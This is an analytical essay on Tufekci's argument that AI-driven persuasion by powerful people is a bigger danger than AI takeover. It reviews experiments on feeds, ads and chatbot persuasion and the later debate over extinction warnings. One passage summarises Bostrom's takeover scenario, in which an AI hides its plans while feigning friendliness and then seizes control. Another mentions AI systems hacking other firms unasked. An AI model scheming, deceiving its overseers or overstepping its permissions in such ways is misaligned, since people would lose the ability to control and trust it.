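# Zeynep Tufekci's argument that AI-driven persuasion, not rogue robots, is the danger to fear

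## What Tufekci argued in 2017

Zeynep Tufekci is a sociologist who studies how digital technology changes politics and everyday life. In 2017 she was an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and a contributing opinion writer for the New York Times, and she had just published *Twitter and Tear Gas*, a book on networked protest. That September she gave a 23-minute talk at TEDGlobal, a conference in New York. In the talk, *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads* (2017), she argued that people should worry most about the powerful using AI to watch and manipulate the public. She said people who fear AI tend to picture robots running amok instead, which she considered a distant threat. Others have since made the same argument, often in disputes over whether AI systems could one day escape human control.

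By 2017, others had already written about that second worry, an AI takeover, in which AI systems act on goals people did not intend and gain control that people cannot win back. The best-known account was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a dense meditation that had nonetheless become a best-seller. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, divides Bostrom's takeover scenario into four phases. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and grows far more capable. It then plans in secret while pretending to be nice. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

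"Existential risk" is a wider term. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined it as a risk of extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks all further technological change, so a permanent tyranny might qualify too.

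Most of the public met these ideas through Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Two months before Tufekci's talk, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", as KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reported. He complained that people would not react until they saw "robots going down the street and killing people", according to Rindels in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. Tufekci was therefore right that the popular picture of AI danger featured robots, but the arguments behind that picture had less to do with them. At the same meeting, Musk worried more about an AI on the network that could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases, according to Morris (2017) in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. Bostrom's list of the abilities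 that would help an AI take control includes "social manipulation". Both sides feared persuasion by machine but disagreed about whose ends the machine would serve.

### Persuasion architecture

Tufekci's central term is "persuasion architecture", a setting arranged to push people towards a choice. Her example is the supermarket checkout, where shops put sweets and gum at a child's eye level so that children will whine for them just as their parents are about to pay. "It's not nice, but it kind of works," Tufekci said. The method is limited because only so many things fit beside the till, and every customer passes the same sweets, although they mostly work on people with small children.

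Online, the same architecture can reach billions of people. Software can infer each person's weaknesses from data and target people one at a time, whereas the shopkeeper had only a general truth about children to go on. It then delivers the result to each person's phone, where nobody else can see it. This privacy matters most for the political half of her argument, because people can't complain about a message that only a stranger received, as they can about sweets at a checkout.

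Tufekci illustrated the inference with an advertiser selling plane tickets to Las Vegas. In the past the advertiser would have guessed at likely buyers, such as men between 25 and 35, or retired couples. Machine learning replaces this guesswork with predictions from data. Facebook holds its users' status updates, private messages, photographs and login locations, and according to Tufekci it even keeps and analyses text that people type and then delete. It buys more data from brokers, firms that trade in records such as people's finances and browsing histories. A learning algorithm finds the characteristics that distinguish people who have bought tickets to Las Vegas before, then uses them to classify new people as likely buyers or not. The resulting model is a matrix of numbers with perhaps millions of rows and columns, and even its programmers can't tell from the numbers how it classifies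 people.

Tufekci raised the possibility that the system had learned that tickets are easier to sell to people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase. Such people tend to overspend and gamble compulsively. The system would have found a pattern correlated with buying without anyone telling it to look for mania, and neither the advertiser nor the person looking at the ad would know what the pattern was.

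Her evidence that this could happen is an anecdote. A computer scientist who had heard the example came up to her afterwards, troubled, and said he had tried to detect the onset of mania from social media posts before clinical symptoms appeared. It had worked very well, but he did not know what the program was detecting and felt he could not publish the result, so nobody can check it. If his account is right, social media posts contain signs of oncoming mania. The anecdote does not show whether any advertising system has found those signs, or whether an ad shown at that moment sells more tickets. Tufekci kept the case hypothetical, but Crotty (2018), summarising the talk for a publishing blog, dropped the "what if" and listed the targeting of bipolar patients beside experiments that Facebook had actually run.

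The example also fits her main claim less well than it first seems to. An advertiser asks for sales, and the software finds a cruel way to get them, without anyone in power deciding to prey on the sick. That is arguably closer to a small case of misaligned AI (a system that pursues something other than what its makers or users intended) than to a ruler manipulating subjects.

### The premises

Tufekci moved quickly from example to example and did not number her points. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

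1. Platforms can find and exploit individual weaknesses at scale.
2. The same machinery sells shoes and politics.
3. People in power will use it.
4. Its influence is hidden, so people will not resist it.
5. Robots running amok are a distant threat.

Therefore what we should fear most is the human use of AI.

Premise 1 has two halves, finding people's weaknesses and exploiting them, and Tufekci gave more evidence for the first. She said algorithms can quite easily use Facebook "likes" alone to infer a person's ethnicity, political views, personality traits, use of addictive substances and whether their parents separated. She granted that these inferences are probabilistic and will sometimes be wrong. As evidence that platforms can also influence people, she cited YouTube's recommendation algorithm (the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually to keep them on the site),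 a Facebook message that raised election turnout, and Facebook's market value. She took that value to show that Facebook's ads must work unless the whole company is a con.

Premise 2 rests on how the systems operate. Software built to predict clicks needs no separate design for political material; "the algorithms do not know the difference," as Tufekci put it. She cited reporters at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, who found that Facebook would let an advertiser target people it had profiled as "Jew haters". Facebook also suggested ways to broaden the audience, and the test cost about 30 dollars. This is a case of microtargeting, the practice of showing different messages to small groups or individuals chosen from data about them. It shows that the same system can deliver commercial and political messages, but not that it works equally well for both. It may well be easier to persuade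 someone to buy boots than to change parties.

To support premise 3, Tufekci pointed out that China was already using face detection to identify and arrest people. She also cited Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which had used dark posts, paid social media posts visible only to people the advertiser selects, to discourage some of his opponent's likely supporters from voting. She predicted that the powerful would be tempted to use such tools, and that the tools' mistakes would not stop them.

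Premise 4 departs from George Orwell's *1984*, which was back on the bestseller lists that year and which Tufekci called the wrong dystopia for this century. She argued that people who live under open terror know it and hate it, and so they resist. An authoritarianism that watches quietly and nudges each person through a private screen would close around them like a spider's web, and "we may not even know we're in it". It is plausible that people don't resist control they can't see. Her claim that they resist control they can see is weaker, because in her own checkout example the sweets still tempt families even though parents know exactly why they are there.

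Tufekci's conclusion ranks AI-driven persuasion as a greater danger than a takeover, but premises 1 to 4 concern only persuasion. They could all be true and a takeover could still be the worse danger. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5. Tufekci said only that the threat of a takeover is distant, and she gave no argument for this. Distance alone does not settle which danger is worse. Bostrom grades a risk by how many people it would affect, how badly, and how probable it is, and a threat that is decades away can still score high on all three.

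Tufekci's claim about what to "fear most" can be read more modestly. In the same passage, she spoke of technology that threatens freedom and dignity "in the near-term future". If "fear most" means "deal with first", her premises come close to supporting the claim. It is then about what people now call near-term harms, which are damage from AI systems already in use, such as surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. If "fear most" means "the greatest danger there is", she needed to estimate the risk of an AI takeover and did not. On either reading, premise 5 is a claim about timing, and later progress in AI could make it false without affecting the other four premises.

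### What she did not claim

Tufekci was more careful than some of those who repeated her argument. She said the robots "might be something to consider" before calling the threat distant. The summary on TED's page for the talk is worded more strongly: the machines "aren't even the real threat". Tufekci also did not claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from near-term harms. That is the distraction argument, and a person can hold either view without the other.

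Tufekci blamed the structures and business models that technology companies were building, not malice. She said that she had read many well-intentioned statements from the people who run companies like Facebook and Google, and that they were not deliberately trying to polarise the world, but that their intentions were not what mattered. A recap on the TED Blog, *Future visions* (2017), told readers that her concern was "the intention behind the technology", which is close to the opposite of her point. In her account, the malice comes later, from an authoritarian or a demagogue who uses machinery that engineers built "merely to get people to click on ads". She also acknowledged that the platforms have real value, having studied how protesters use them and how they help people get round censorship.

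The fear Tufekci set aside was of "humanoid robots run amok", and she mentioned the film *The Terminator*. People who retell the argument often shorten this to "killer robots", but that is also the common name for autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. Tufekci did not discuss those weapons. A government's deliberate use of them would in any case fit the danger she warned about, since it is a use of AI by people in power.

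Tufekci proposed broad remedies and admitted that she had no simple recipe. She wanted to change how companies develop digital technology and the incentives, economic and otherwise, that they build into it. She named three obstacles: algorithms that companies keep secret, machine-learning models that nobody can interpret, and the indiscriminate collection of personal data. Publishing the code would help with the secrecy but do little to make the models interpretable. She called for AI that supports human goals and is "constrained by our human values", but conceded that people might not easily agree on what those terms mean. Her most concrete demand, near the end, was for a digital economy in which people's data and attention are not for sale to the "highest-bidding authoritarian or demagogue". She did not say how the platforms should be funded without advertising.

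### Before and after the talk

Tufekci had made most of the argument by 2014. In *Engineering the public* (2014), a peer-reviewed paper in the journal First Monday, she examined how big data, computer modelling and behavioural science were changing political campaigns. She put the case more bluntly that July in *Facebook and Engineering the Public* (2014), a post on her blog, technosociology. Facebook had just drawn criticism for altering the news feeds of 689,000 users to see whether moods were contagious. Tufekci thought the row over research ethics missed the larger issue, since Facebook ran such experiments daily whether or not it published them. Older political advertising relied on broad types like the "soccer mom", which never really fitted anyone. Now a company or a campaign could model each person, and modelling "means having answers without making it known you are asking". She called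 this a Gramscian form of control, after the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote about rulers who govern by winning consent. She argued that this kind of control, which works by seduction, is more effective than control by fear.

The post includes premises 1, 3 and 4, as well as the worry about elections. However, it makes no comparison with runaway robots and lacks the talk's emphasis on models that their own makers cannot interpret.

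Six months after the talk, Tufekci (2018) narrowed the argument to a single company. Her New York Times column, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, argued that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers towards ever more extreme videos. She had tested this herself with a few accounts and topics, a method that Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called unscientific, and she acknowledged that good data was hard to come by. She again blamed commercial incentives rather than a plot by a "cabal" of engineers. Google sells viewers' attention, so it earns more the longer they watch. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps refilling customers' plates with sugary, fatty food and tells the health department that it is only serving what people want. Unlike the TED talk, the column does not involve a demagogue, and it attributes the harm to an algorithm that pursues viewing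 time.

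## How much feeds, targeted ads and chatbots change what people think and do

### YouTube and X

In the talk, Tufekci's evidence about YouTube came from her own viewing. In 2016 she rewatched recordings of Trump's rallies for her research, and YouTube began to play her white supremacist videos, each more extreme than the last. Videos of Hillary Clinton or Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and one about vegetarianism led to one about veganism. She guessed that the algorithm had learned that people stay longer when offered something more "hardcore". The worry is both that the recommendations get more extreme and that viewers' opinions follow them.

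In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) mainly tested the second part, in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, using recommendations copied from YouTube. In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some got a slanted list, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the last one. Others got an even split. They watched for 23 minutes on average and answered questions about the policy a week before watching and right afterwards.

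Liberals who got the slanted list chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives who got it chose conservative videos 12 points more often. But the list barely changed their policy opinions. Nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment was less realistic but tested stronger exposure by making some people watch a sequence of videos that grew steadily more extreme. Their opinions hardly changed either.

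The recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected did not get more extreme, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones. However, YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and these experiments began in 2021, so they can't show what YouTube recommended in 2016. Tufekci may well have accurately described what it recommended to her. The slanted list partly addresses this problem because it shows how an algorithm more one-sided than YouTube's would affect opinions. It still can't show what years of viewing would do, or rule out large effects on a few susceptible people. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided white nationalism and vaccines, which are among the topics that worried Tufekci most.

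An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, lasted much longer and found more. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to stay on one feed setting for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Half, chosen at random, used X's algorithmic feed, and the rest used a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

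Switching the algorithm on shifted policy views to the right among people who had been using the chronological feed. They became 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on the politics of people who already had it.

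This asymmetry changes how to interpret the best-known earlier result. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm they studied led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and that people kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed built from those accounts is still shaped by the algorithm. The Meta experiment may therefore have found no effect because the algorithm had already influenced users before it was removed.

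The X finding about switching on the algorithmic feed rests on 1,206 people, all of whom had at some point chosen the chronological feed over the default. They may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, which could explain some of the asymmetry between switching the feed on and switching it off. The numbers might also be different on Facebook.

Even so, the experiment supports premise 1, that platforms can find and exploit weaknesses at scale, insofar as it shows that a feed can shift opinions. It also qualifies premise 2, that the same machinery sells shoes and politics. Seven weeks of the algorithm changed opinions on current issues but not party loyalty, which is apparently harder to shift. The feed's rightward tilt may not have required an owner who intended it. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing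 content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. That fits Tufekci's view that structures matter more than intentions.

### The election message

Tufekci told her audience that a Facebook message shown once in 2010 had brought out 340,000 extra voters. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), the original paper, supports that total. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a reminder to vote, with small photographs of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 people saw the reminder without the faces, and 613,000 saw nothing. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing, while the version without faces had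 no effect.

Only about 60,000 of the 340,000 votes came directly from people who saw the message. The other 280,000 came from its effect on their close friends, and Bond and colleagues thought that some of this influence probably passed face to face. Everyone in the main group got the same reminder, rather than one that software had tailored to their private weaknesses, and it worked largely through people they already knew. The experiment measured turnout, not changes in whom people supported.

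Tufekci went on to ask what would happen if a platform turned out only one candidate's supporters, and the number is still useful for estimating that. Spread over 61 million people, 340,000 votes is about 0.56 votes per 100 people. At that rate, showing the message once to 900,000 of a candidate's supporters in one state would add about 5,000 votes. In 2016, that would have been enough to flip New Hampshire, which Clinton won by about 2,700 votes, but not Michigan, Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, which Trump won by about 10,700, 22,700 and 44,300. To close the gap in Michigan at the same rate, the platform would have had to reach about 1.9 million Clinton supporters.

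This estimate could be too low or too high. The 340,000 includes only voters whom the researchers could match to records, so the true rate may be higher. But most of the effect came through friends, and some friends would support the other candidate.

Tufekci also asked how anyone would know about such influence. Premise 4, that the influence is hidden and so people will not resist it, looks strong here. Bond and colleagues needed a control group of hundreds of thousands to detect the effect, and only Facebook could create one. An outsider looking at the election returns would be very unlikely to spot a half-point rise in turnout among one side's supporters.

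### Dark posts and political ads

The talk's other voting example was the Trump campaign's use of dark posts aimed at groups such as Black men in Philadelphia. Tufekci quoted a campaign official who predicted that the posts would "dramatically affect" Clinton's ability to turn these voters out. The prediction came from the campaign itself, and Facebook would not release the posts for anyone to check.

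The closest evidence is a January 2026 study, *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026), which examined ads from groups that hid who they were. According to On Wisconsin, UW–Madison's alumni magazine, more than 10,000 people installed an app that recorded every ad they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Turnout was about 1.9 percentage points lower among those who saw ads discouraging them from voting. According to the university's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, bought many of the ads and used terms such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." to find nonwhite users. The study therefore does not measure the effect of the Trump campaign's own posts.

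It is also observational. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) describes a comparison between people who saw the ads and people who did not. The advertisers chose who saw them, and Kim says the ads were designed for communities that already distrusted government and elections. People with that distrust may vote less whether or not they see the ads, and it is hard to be sure that statistical adjustment has removed the difference. The university's extrapolation that the ads may have kept 4.7 million people from voting deserves even more caution. If 4.7 million people are 1.9% of the population used, that population is about 247 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States at the time, so the extrapolation seems to assume that the ads reached nearly everyone.

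A randomised experiment with 2 million persuadable voters in five battleground states points to smaller effects (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023). For eight months in 2020, an $8.9 million social media advertising programme urged people in the treatment group to vote against Trump and for Joe Biden. It had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure is no larger than its standard error. These ads did not tell anyone to stay at home, so the experiment doesn't refute Kim's result, but it does make 1.9 points look high.

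Ads do little to change votes, either. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that campaign ads moved vote choice by 0.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on newer experiments, also gives a realistic estimate of less than one point.

### Chatbots

The systems Tufekci described in 2017 chose which message each person saw. Chatbots can also write the message and answer objections, and a conversation with one persuades people far more than seeing an ad does.

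*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. In the studies of opinion, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The table gives the average shift in each group, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

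| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had picked the issues and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. They lost to the AI, and lost again after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

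The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people's views shifted, and this hardly depended on whether the claims were true. Participants were poor at noticing false claims.

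AI persuasion can also change behaviour. In a separate study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 points. It also found that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour, so a large shift in stated opinion is a poor guide to what people will do.

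Chatbots' effect on people's views mostly fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The remaining shift was still detectable, unlike the human persuaders' effect.

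Little of this power came from tailoring messages to individuals, which is a problem for premise 1. In Tufekci's account, AI persuades people by exploiting their individual vulnerabilities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that training and prompting a model to persuade mattered more than personalising its messages. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, likewise argues that chatbots shift political attitudes by producing large amounts of plausible information, with no need for psychological profiles. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message, and a chatbot does adapt to what the person has just typed, but it can do so without personal data from a broker.

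The evidence against premise 4 is even stronger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

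If people resisted influence whenever they could see it, the open conversation should have done worse than the covert one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite similar evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. The experiment is not a clean test of secrecy, though, because the open conversation also packed much more argument into one sitting, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy. But hiding itself limits a chatbot, because one that must go unnoticed can't say very much, and saying a lot is what persuades people. A feed can change the mix of posts all day without anyone noticing, so premise 4 fits the X experiment better than it fits chatbots.

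Persuasion also depends on getting people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance, because the researchers pay people to take part. An ad can reach someone scrolling past, but a chatbot needs someone willing to spend a quarter of an hour discussing the minimum wage. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. That is too strong as a general claim, since half-point effects would be very hard to see from outside, but it is a fair objection to anyone who treats the 21 points as an election forecast.

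### A giant con or a dangerous power

Facebook could be worth nearly half a trillion dollars without being either of the things Tufekci inferred from that value, "a giant con" or a dangerous power of influence. Suppose an advertiser pays $10 for every 1,000 views and makes $40 profit on each sale before ad costs. Then 4,000 views cost $40, and the ad breaks even if they produce one extra sale. With two extra sales the advertiser doubles its money, although 3,998 of the 4,000 views achieved nothing. A company can therefore grow very rich by selling cheap ads that hardly ever change what anyone does. Facebook's market value is weak evidence that it can steer people, and even weaker evidence that it can steer their votes.

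A tiny effect on each person can still decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If a message won one extra vote for every 4,000 people who saw it, a campaign could have made up that margin by reaching about 2.1 million people. Rival campaigns can buy the same ads, so their efforts partly cancel out. But they can't buy the placement Facebook gave its own message in 2010, at the top of 60 million feeds. A platform with as many users as Facebook could use that placement to swing a close race, even if its message were only slightly persuasive.

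## How the argument was used against warnings of AI takeover

The persuasion experiments test only half of Tufekci's comparison. The other half, that an AI takeover is the lesser worry, has become a common answer to people who warn about one. Writers who give this answer often run four claims together:

- Near-term harms deserve priority.
- A takeover is distant or unlikely.
- The danger comes from people with power, not from machines.
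- Talk of takeover distracts from real harms.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Someone might expect a takeover within ten years and still want governments to deal with discriminatory software first, because governments already know how. Someone else might think a takeover impossible but see no harm in discussing it. The claim about distraction needs a different kind of evidence from the rest, because it is about the effects of talking about AI rather than AI itself. Tufekci makes every claim on the list except that one in her 2017 talk.

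### From Chollet to the critics of 2026

François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, made much the same argument soon after Tufekci. He had already written an essay against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. Boaz (2017) replied to that essay in December 2017 in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In 2018, Chollet's *What worries me about AI* turned to mass manipulation through social media feeds.

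Chollet's account of the mechanism is more exact than Tufekci's. A social network can observe people's opinions through their likes and messages, and it can also choose what they see. An algorithm with both powers can show people something, measure whether their opinions moved in the desired direction, and adjust. Without anyone writing propaganda, it could show a post with an unwelcome opinion mainly to people who will attack it, and a post with a welcome opinion to people who will applaud. "The issue is not AI itself. The issue is control," Chollet wrote, and proposed that users should set the goals of their own feeds.

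Chollet described what such an algorithm could do, which is not evidence that a platform was doing it. He also worked for Google, a possible conflict of interest. He thought search engines were much less dangerous than social networks, and in Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* he said Facebook was the only company whose product was an opaque newsfeed of this kind. Tufekci's own target that spring was YouTube, which Google owns.

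The argument got a much larger audience in May 2023, when AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gather power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to do this.

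Lazar and colleagues also told the signatories that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once, and that if not, more urgent risks should come first. This dilemma leaves out people who think the danger is perhaps ten years away and that preparing for it will take about that long. Lazar and colleagues said that most signatories probably thought a takeover was distant, but did not argue this themselves.

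Narayanan later went further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. He and Sayash Kapoor rejected the picture of AI as something like a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet.

O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made the distraction argument central to *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that December. He called talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power". He argued that while people debate whether a future machine might eliminate humanity, they are not discussing the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. In his view, the talk also presents the heads of AI companies as reluctant guardians who need a great deal of capital and very little regulation.

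In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Whatever the signatories of 2023 had thought, these people did not consider the danger distant.

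Critics answered within days, with different arguments. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, disputed the forecast itself, writing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, also dismissed extinction but put more weight on who is responsible. Merchant argued that AI companies had built mass surveillance systems, supplied governments with kill lists and allowed their systems to hack other companies, and that AI had done these things because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to.

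But allowing something is not the same as directing it. If a company's system breaks into another firm's computers when nobody asked it to, that looks more like misaligned AI than like a powerful person using a tool. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, identify a related weakness in arguments that blame human failings. One can trace any accident with any technology to somebody's bad decision. If that makes people the danger, the claim is true of every technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

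Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), accepted that a future superintelligence might be dangerous and argued only that present harms are already immense. In his main example, taken from CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot for a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components. Aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding before officials checked the report and called off the operation. The example doesn't fit either side's picture very well, because it involved neither powerful people manipulating the public nor a machine pursuing its own goals. But a war between nuclear powers could threaten human survival, so an error by an existing system can be both a near-term harm and an existential risk.

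The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had just called for a slowdown when Lennard (2026) wrote *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She declined to guess whether they believed their own warnings, but wrote that either way, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing known harms. Lazar and colleagues had said that sincere signatories would owe the public a shutdown. A slowdown is much less than that, but it is a step towards it, and Lennard treated the call for one as grounds for suspicion. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, called the extinction claims overblown. She said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules meant to restrain them.

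The table sorts these critics by the claims they make. A dash means the claim is not clearly part of the author's case.

| Author | Near-term harms first | Takeover distant or unlikely | Danger is people with power | Takeover talk distracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufekci, 2017 talk | yes | distant | yes | – |
| Chollet, 2018 | yes | unlikely (in the earlier essay) | yes | – |
| Lazar and colleagues, 2023 | yes | distant, by the signatories' own lights | yes | partly |
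| O'Sullivan, 2025 | yes | "theoretical" | yes | yes |
| Newport, 2026 | – | unlikely | – | – |
| Merchant, 2026 | yes | unlikely | yes | may do the reverse |
| Jacobin, 2026 | yes | – | – | yes |
| Lennard, 2026 | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Gebru in Democracy Now!, 2026 | yes | "overblown" | yes | partly |

The resemblance to Tufekci's talk is not evidence that she influenced these writers. Lazar and colleagues do not mention her, and few texts in this dispute cite the TED talk by name. Ingram's 2026 newsletter *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?* does invoke her against fears of killer robots, but it draws on a lecture she gave eight years after the talk, when she was making a different argument.

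### Tufekci's later lectures

In late 2023 Tufekci was still making much the same argument as in 2017. In GZERO Media's *Talking AI*, an interview recorded at the Paris Peace Forum, she said that people paid too much attention to whether AI would become smarter than humans and too little to what it made cheap. She considered cheaper tools "at the hands of the powerful" much more likely than Arnold Schwarzenegger arriving from the future. She called whether smarter AI would bring existential risk "the other question" and did not discuss it further.

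Tufekci's examples had moved from advertising to employment. An employer might correct a hiring system for racial and gender bias and never learn that the system was also rejecting people prone to depression. The employer might also look for likely union organisers. Investigating one person used to cost about $10,000, she said, whereas a system that was right 80% of the time might do it for 10 cents.

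Suppose a company has 50,000 employees, of whom 500 might organise a union. Investigating everyone would have cost $500 million, and the software does it for $5,000. If it classifies 80% of each group correctly, it flags 400 of the 500 likely organisers, along with 9,900 people who had no plans to organise. A company that only wanted to keep unions out might not care about the 9,900. This is a stronger version of Tufekci's 2017 point that errors would not stop the powerful from using such tools, and it doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

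By 2025 she was calling this sort of AI "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence". Princeton CITP's seminar notice, *Risks and Turbulence from Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence*, defines it as AI that may not outperform people or even older technology but is fast, cheap and usable at scale. She usually compared it to the car. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, she told an MIT audience that cars beat horses because they were easier to get, not because they were faster.

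She took this argument to the AI field in December 2025, in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) put the audience at nearly 10,000. Her abstract, NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, argues that societies rely on some things being difficult. A thoughtful cover letter shows an applicant's interest because it takes time to write, and an essay shows that a student has practised thinking. When AI makes these things easy to produce, they stop proving anything, and the same is true of photographs, recordings and testimony.

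She wrote that good-enough intelligence could therefore cause chaos "long before, or if ever, AGI is reached". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. "If ever" goes further than the word "distant", used in 2017, because it expresses doubt that the technology behind a takeover will arrive at all.

In the abstract, Tufekci compares AI to the printing press to show how much damage a useful technology can do. She blames printing for religious wars that she claims killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined. That can't be right on a world scale, because the Thirty Years' War, the deadliest of those wars, killed roughly 1% of humanity, while the Second World War killed about 3%. The claim might hold for the worst-hit parts of Germany. Her underlying point, that people in the early days of printing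 badly misjudged its effects, doesn't depend on it.

Some in the audience felt that Tufekci was telling them what they already knew. Ingram quotes an account in The Atlantic of a man who objected that AI researchers were aware of these problems with trust and truth. Tufekci answered that she mostly heard researchers discuss mass unemployment and human extinction.

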